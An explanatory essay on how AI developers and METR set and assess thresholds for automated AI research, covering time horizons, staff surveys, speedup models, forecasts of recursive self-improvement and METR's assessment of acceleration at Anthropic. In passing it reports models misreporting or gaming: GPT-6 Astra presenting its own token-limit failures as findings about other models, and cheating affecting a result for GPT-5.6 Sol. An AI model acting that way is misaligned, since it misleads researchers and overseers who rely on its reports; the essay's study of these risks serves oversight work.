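The 80% horizons were more reassuring. Opus 4.6's was slightly over an hour, far below five hours. GPT-6 Astra's estimated range includes five hours, so that model may or may not have passed that mark.

METR had called a 20-hour horizon safe without saying where danger begins, so passing it doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but evaluators then need another argument for safety. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded from evidence other than the horizon that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI R&D. METR (2026) was less sure about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. It called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI R&D.

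### The thresholds in three companies' frameworks

Under the version of Anthropic's policy effective from July 2026, a model crosses the AI R&D threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress were twice as fast as expected and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research, and if automation were plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

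Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025 and still METR's reference point for GPT-5.6 Sol, defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

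The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate levels for acceleration and automation. One is a substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 rate. The other is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable total cost.

None of these thresholds names a success rate.

| Developer and threshold | What a model would have to do | Verdict in 2026 |
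|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D | Replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Mythos 5.1 (September): risk low, well below human staff |
| OpenAI, High | Act as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | GPT-5.6 models (July): below |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman researcher, or cut a model generation to a fifth of the time | GPT-5.6 Sol (June): below, according to METR |
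| Google DeepMind, automation | Replace any AI research team at comparable cost | Gemini 4 Argon (October): some components automated, people still involved |

The first verdict is from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, and the second is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers Sol and two smaller models. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google made what it calls a holistic assessment of the risk from automated machine learning research.

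An agent could cross one company's threshold without crossing another's. One that could replace research staff at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's. An agent that needed regular correction might still reach OpenAI's High level, because human assistants also work under supervision, but it would not meet the other companies' automation thresholds, however much time it saved.

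A cost limit implies a minimum success rate only if the framework also sets rules for checking and retrying. Suppose an agent's attempt costs a tenth as much as a researcher's work. If checking were free and retries were independent, a 2% success rate would meet Anthropic's fivefold limit. If nobody could tell good results from bad ones, the agent would have to be about as reliable as the researcher.

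#### When Anthropic named a success rate

Anthropic's 2023 policy came much closer to a testable threshold for autonomy. It set the pass mark at an aggregate success rate of 50% on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anyone with the tasks could have repeated the test to check the result.

The pass mark also became outdated quickly. By METR's measurements, agents can now complete software tasks of that length more than half the time, yet Anthropic considers its models well below the level of its own researchers. The pass mark's tasks differed from METR's, but a threshold that seemed to give early warning in 2023 would have been reached long before the danger it was meant to signal.

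In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the pass mark with a description of a job. Under the wording reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would meet the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up the scaling of AI. By July 2026, the description covered the work of the entire research staff, a much higher bar.

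The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current version separates the company's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

### After the tests stopped giving answers

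In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI R&D threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR described even its enlarged task suite as nearly saturated. Evaluators turned to people's opinions, records of how staff use AI, and broader expert assessments.

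#### Staff surveys

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to reach its verdict on Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey.

The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who thought the chance was 1% or 49% would have ticked the same box, although a 49% chance of crossing a safety threshold is alarming. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

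Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question again. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, it could correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the other 11 may also have misunderstood the threshold.

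Employees could also see from the survey's title that it was about a safety level, and from its opening that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out. METR doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. In its 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field after months of public use. Evidence from public use is useful, but it comes too late for deciding whether to release a model.

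METR also objected to the threshold itself. If AI ran all the experiments and did all the engineering while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. A survey about replacing researchers could miss this.

A survey can cover things that no automatic test measures, such as whether an agent notices that an experiment is pointless. The respondents know the job and have seen the model fail at it. But a survey doesn't provide a success rate or a task length. It also doesn't provide a meaningful confidence interval, because the 16 respondents share an employer and much of the same experience, so their opinions aren't independent.

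#### Records of internal use

Records of delegated work, such as OpenAI's, show both the success rate and the task length, and they cover the work that the threshold is about. But the evaluator can't control which tasks are included, and outsiders see only what the company publishes.

Anthropic gave METR unpublished information about how its staff used AI, along with examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes. METR said this made the risk look lower, but not low enough without outside evidence. METR's first Frontier Risk Report drew on information about internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. METR said that when progress was easy to verify, agents could finish software projects that take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgement.

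A separate time horizon for each kind of task is more informative for a threshold than one average horizon. An agent could have a 50% horizon of several weeks on rewriting programs and still be unable to run a research project. A single figure for "AI R&D tasks" would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind the evaluator included.

#### Expert judgement

METR's verdict on Mythos 5.2's ability at checkable tasks relied mainly on one training-speed task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Experts can give weight to evidence that can't be put on a shared scale, and they can discount a benchmark result that looks wrong. But nobody can recalculate a word like "unlikely", which could mean a 2% chance to one reader and a 30% chance to another.

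Disagreements are therefore hard to settle. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Anthropic's verdict on automated research under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Mowshowitz and Anthropic could at least have argued about whether the number was right if the threshold had been numerical.

METR has since shifted its attention from single models to the companies that build them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying how well a company's agents are aligned, whether they could cause serious harm unnoticed, and how much automation is accelerating progress inside the company. Studying the acceleration directly avoids having to guess which success rate would cause it, but can detect it only after it has begun.

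### How to word a threshold

Anthropic argues that AI is advancing too fast for a company to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. What happened to the two-to-eight-hour tasks supports this. But the company also concedes that flexible wording leaves room for very different views of what good risk assessment is. A compromise is to pair a broad description of the danger with a precise test and a date by which the developer must review that test.

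For ruling out automated AI research, such a test might read:

> Stronger safeguards apply unless the developer shows, with 95% confidence, that the agent can complete fewer than 20% of AI research engineering tasks that take a newly hired engineer about 40 hours. The agent gets ten attempts at each task and up to one hour of human help per attempt. A task counts as completed if at least one attempt succeeds.

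The figures of 40 hours and 20% are only examples. A developer would have to justify its own figures based on the danger, much as METR did with the tenfold speed-up.

The tasks need a fixed public description, but the examples should be private so that developers can't train on them. The threshold should also specify the version of the task suite and whose completion time determines task length, since changing either can change the result even if the agent stays the same.

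Stating the number of attempts matters as much as stating the success rate. An agent with an independent 7% chance of success on each attempt would complete about half of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, even though its average success rate would be well below a 20% threshold.

A test should give the agent as much human help as it would have in the scenario of concern. Researchers inside an AI company will correct their agents, so a test without any help could badly understate what the agents contribute. For rogue replication, the evaluator should test the agent alone, because the concern is that it will operate without people.

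The developer could meet the example's standard if the agent completed none of 14 different tasks, or at most five of 50. Having one person do each of the 50 tasks would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A developer that finds this too expensive could use fewer tasks and accept that a weaker agent might trigger the safeguards.

A claim that an agent can do the same work alone needs different wording: "With 95% confidence, the agent completes at least 90% of these tasks on its first attempt, without human help." To support that claim, the agent would have to attempt 29 different tasks with no failures.

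The wording also has to cover tests that give no clear result. GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen above or below a 40-hour threshold depending only on how cheating was treated. The example puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the safeguards apply when the result is unclear. If the burden were reversed, the safeguards would not apply on the same evidence.

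## From task reliability to claims about AI improving AI

A limit on 40-hour research engineering tasks makes sense only if success on such tasks affects how fast AI research moves. AI developers set limits like this because they fear *recursive self-improvement*, a process in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Getting from a time horizon to a claim about that process takes five steps, and the agent's success rate matters in a different way at each one:

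1. Agents complete long research tasks. A time horizon measures this, at whatever success rate the evaluator chose.
2. Researchers hand those tasks to agents. They may do so at a low success rate if failures are cheap and easy to spot.
3. Each result takes less human time. The saving shrinks if people have to check everything and redo what failed.
4. Research as a whole goes faster. Work that agents can't do still takes as long as before, and experiments still need computing power.
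5. The models get better. Undetected errors do the most damage here, because researchers build on them. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Astra reported failures caused by its own token limit as a finding about other models, and a mistake like that could misdirect a team for weeks.

On the AXRP podcast in September 2025, Rein said METR would become much more concerned at a horizon of roughly 40 hours, since people might then be able to delegate weeks of work efficiently. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, agents have reached that level. But Rein said he had become less sure of that threshold after METR's trial found that programmers misjudged how much AI helped them. He thought the limit might be people's ability to specify tasks clearly.

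### How much human time agents save

A simple model covers the middle of the chain. Suppose agents do a share *f* of the work that people used to do, and people spend a fraction *c* of the saved time checking it. Work that used to take a person one hour now takes (1 − *f*) + *fc* hours, so the labour speedup is:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *fc*)

If agents do 80% of the work, the speedup is 3.6-fold when checking takes a tenth of the saved time, but only 1.7-fold when it takes half. Even if checking took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed fivefold, because people still do the other 20%. Filan made a similar point to Rein, saying that if self-improvement takes five skills, an AI with all five is far more consequential than one with four.

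The formula assumes every result passes the check. If agents succeed at a share *p* of their tasks and people redo the rest, *fc* becomes *f*(*c* + 1 − *p*). The table keeps *f* at 80%.

| Agent's success rate | Speedup if checking takes 10% of the saved time | Speedup if checking takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.0 |

An agent that succeeds half the time saves about a third of the labour if its output takes little work to check, but saves nothing if checking takes a lot of work.

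The model is an illustration, not an estimate for any company. It leaves out the time people spend writing requests, the errors they miss, and the value of work they would otherwise not have had time to try. It also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. METR had related problems when it repeated its trial of AI tools. Some programmers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others ran several agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured the benefit. METR concluded that recent models speed programmers up, probably by more than its raw data suggested, but that the trial's design had become unreliable.

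Above all, the model leaves out computing power.

### From faster labour to faster progress

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas and to train the final model. Rein warned that a company could have many times more research labour and still progress slowly because it lacked computing power and data.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that computing power is scarce. After the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, their processor allocation in the affected training work fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI, researchers offset about 85% of the decline by allocating more processors to other models, so they evidently had many other experiments waiting.

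Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how large a labour speedup it would take to double the pace of progress. She measures progress as growth in *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computing power counts as a doubling. The calculation has three steps:

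1. If growth in training compute doesn't change, algorithms have to do all the extra work. They would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. These figures correspond to training compute having supplied between a third and a half of earlier growth. Cotra widened the range to two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments is fixed, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour. The required labour speedup is therefore the square of two to three, or about four to nine.
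3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Keeping up the faster pace takes a growing labour speedup, which Cotra puts at perhaps tenfold by now.

The second step depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to computing power. If the two have equal weight, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes a sixfold labour speedup. The required speedup falls to less than fourfold if labour has 70% of the weight, and rises to more than twentyfold if it has 30%.

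If we run the first two steps backwards, the simple model implies that a 3.6-fold labour speedup would make algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast and overall progress about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. A 1.7-fold speedup would speed up overall progress by only 15 to 20%. The only difference between the two cases is that checking takes a tenth of the saved time in the first and half in the second.

#### Evidence for a large labour speedup

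Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold from internal models, which is close to her estimate. But such self-reports were misleading in METR's original trial.

Output figures have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines of code without measuring their value.

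A tenfold speedup is also different from having ten times as many workers. Cotra compares the speedup to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. Ten assistants who each need instructions and may duplicate one another's work are less useful than those extra days. A company can therefore run ten times as many agents without getting close to a tenfold speedup.

### Which horizon forecasters use

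Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons must choose a success rate and a task length at which AI would transform research. AI 2027 used the 80% horizon. The AI Futures Project, which created AI 2027, still relies on METR's measure and called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Witkin reports.

Requiring a higher success rate is partly equivalent to requiring longer tasks. If an agent's success curve were as steep as the earlier example agent's, an 80% horizon of one working year would imply a 50% horizon of five years. The agent would also complete about 99.8% of one-day tasks, if nothing else limited its reliability. A forecaster who requires 80% success on very long tasks is therefore also requiring near-perfect reliability on much shorter ones.

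The table shows when agents would reach different horizons if GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of 40 hours at its release in September 2026 and 80% horizons are a fifth as long.

| Horizon required | 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 50% success, doubling every 196 days | 80% success, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | December 2027 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
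| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 | December 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | January 2030 | June 2031 | September 2032 |

At the faster growth rate, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by eight months, and requiring ten-year tasks instead of one-month tasks delays it by 25 months. Requiring 99% success on one-month tasks would add 22 to 28 months to the April 2027 date, depending on the curve. The required task length matters as much as the reliability level, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

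The dates also assume that every doubling takes equally long. The AI Futures Project's later model replaces this assumption with a factor for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. In his METR note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa reports that changing this factor alone can move the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI able to do all of a company's coding, from 2028 to 2050.

Small changes in the trend move the forecast by more than a year. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, agents would reach an 80% horizon of ten years in October 2028 instead of January 2030. If each took 10% longer, they would reach it in mid-2032. Growth might well become faster than exponential eventually, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on its horizon. Kwa says there is little data on how far growth would depart from a steady exponential.

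He also asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI can complete a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none. METR's tasks include no conversation with a person, so a horizon measured on them could mean either.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) defines its end point as a share of the work instead of a horizon. Kwa's median forecast, under deliberately conservative assumptions, was that AI would do more than 99% of AI research and development in late 2032. Doing 99% of the work is different from being 99% reliable. In the simple model above, agents that did 99% of the work would speed up labour a hundredfold if nobody had to check it, but only ninefold if checking took a tenth of the saved time. Kwa also assumed the growth rates of early 2026, so faster progress since then would make the forecast date earlier.

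Forecasters disagree about how much a long horizon would prove. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI was unlikely to reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and even this would probably not lead to full automation of AI research in the time available. Agents would now reach that 80% threshold in December 2027 if the faster trend continued.

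A later Redwood Research essay, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would have 50% horizons of years to decades on fairly hard software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check. But it put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from about 15%. On this view, an agent could have a horizon of decades on easily checked software tasks and still be unable to do much of a researcher's job.

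### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so "can carry out" could mean succeeding in one attempt out of ten or in nine.

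Extending the curve fitted to OpenAI's own October figures suggests that agents would have only about a 17% chance of completing a three-day task without help. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the extrapolation goes well beyond the longest band used in the fit and the definition allows for human direction. But such a low rate would make the amount of direction important. An intern who needs a correction once a day is useful, but correcting one every half hour may take more time than the work is worth.

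People also decide which tasks to define. According to OpenAI, they still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

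OpenAI also said that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI was counting how long agents ran, whether or not they achieved anything, but Kahn took the figure to mean three days of research output.

The number of experiments per active researcher is a more direct measure of output, and it reached a record in August. OpenAI said its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so agents may not account for the whole increase. It expects researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress, as the simple model predicts.

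### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August doesn't include a success rate or a task length. Claude might have led those tasks after failing at many others, or researchers might have given it few tasks that it couldn't do. People still supervised the tasks that Claude led and did part of the work.

Claude's 26% share of the work is too small to produce a large speedup on its own. If that share took no human time and nothing else changed, labour would be 1.35 times as productive. For labour to be four times as productive, the lower end of Cotra's range, people would have to do the other 74% of the work about three times as fast as before. For a tenfold speedup, they would have to do it more than seven times as fast.

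That is possible because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. An engineer who designs a program and has Claude write most of it might finish several times faster. But anyone who cites the 26% as evidence of a large speedup is relying mostly on the other 74%, which the figure doesn't describe.

Anthropic put Claude's share at under 1% in February, and the growth since then is more striking than the share's current size. Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and expected Claude to be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and plausibly to be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this forecast as agreeing with other methods.

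Extrapolating a share this way assumes that the remaining work is similar to the work Claude has already taken over, but researchers probably delegated the easiest tasks first. Claude also supplied ratings for the estimate, so the result depends on how well it can judge who led a piece of work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing roughly fifteen staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

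METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
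| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about twice, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the earlier pace. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

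The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

If points at the top of the index are easier to gain, part of the measured acceleration comes from how the index is scaled. METR also warned that scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are getting closer to the maximum, which could distort the estimate.

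#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Other factors probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025.

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By the first two steps of Cotra's calculation, this requires a four- to sixfold labour speedup. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast, a roughly twofold speedup is enough. METR's range is therefore consistent with either a dramatic or a modest change in researchers' productivity.

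Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August risk report, it acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of that report, where the central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

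Any reasonable margin of error around a factor of 1.97 includes two. The public wording was literally true, but it suggested a clear distance from the threshold, which the private report didn't support. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

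#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and, according to Bot Mutiny, details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can examine the AECI estimate and argue about its assumptions, but they can't check the 80% attribution because, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for it were redacted. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

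The assessors had some reasons to be lenient. One had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and METR noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. But Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another forecaster, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who report a larger effect than they expected are less likely to have been looking for it.

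### Many unreliable agents, or a few good judges

METR's tests of judgement, published two weeks after the assessment, are the best evidence that agents are still limited. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful, though designing evaluations is part of AI research, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks relevant to speeding up AI research, and no program can check the answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

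These results are compatible with a doubling of progress, because agents don't need to be reliable to speed up research. Suppose 200 agents each try a different change to a training program, and each has an independent 2% chance of making it faster. There is a 98% chance that at least one succeeds. Timing the runs shows which changes worked, so people spend almost no time on the 196 or so failures.

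A low success rate can also be enough when people have to judge the results. If a researcher needs 40 hours to design an evaluation and one hour to judge an agent's design, the agent saves time once more than one design in 40 is useful. If judging a design properly takes a ten-hour pilot experiment, more than one in four has to be useful. Finding no useful designs in a small sample can't rule out a success rate of one in 40.

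METR's own assessment supports this optimistic view of unreliable agents. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". If the rest of the assessment is right, Anthropic's progress roughly doubled before agents could make such contributions. METR also tested public models on the judgement tasks, whereas AI companies use stronger models internally, with far more computing power for each problem.

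The argument that judgement is the limit starts from what the AECI measures. METR's conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and its link to wider ability is uncertain. Epoch AI separately analysed whether AI progress had accelerated. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can therefore train models heavily. A fourth measure showed no clear acceleration, but Epoch had too little data to rule it out. AI may therefore be speeding up the improvement of skills that are easy to score, while skills such as choosing a research direction improve more slowly.

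Judgement also becomes more important as everything else gets faster. If choosing directions and interpreting results used to take 10% of researchers' time and agents can't help with either, the labour speedup can't exceed tenfold. Cotra thinks Anthropic may already need about that much speedup to maintain its present pace. Large numbers of agents could even slow down the interpretation of results, since somebody has to read what they produce.

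The evidence supports the optimistic view of the acceleration so far, but supports it much less for full automation. Unreliable agents can help double the pace of progress while people make the main decisions, but replacing those people would take agents whose judgement needs little checking. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This would require the agents' judgement to improve fast enough that it never limits progress, and enough computing power to test their ideas.

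*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because Anthropic redacted the details, outsiders can't tell whether METR considered human judgement and found it wasn't a limit, or had no way to measure it.
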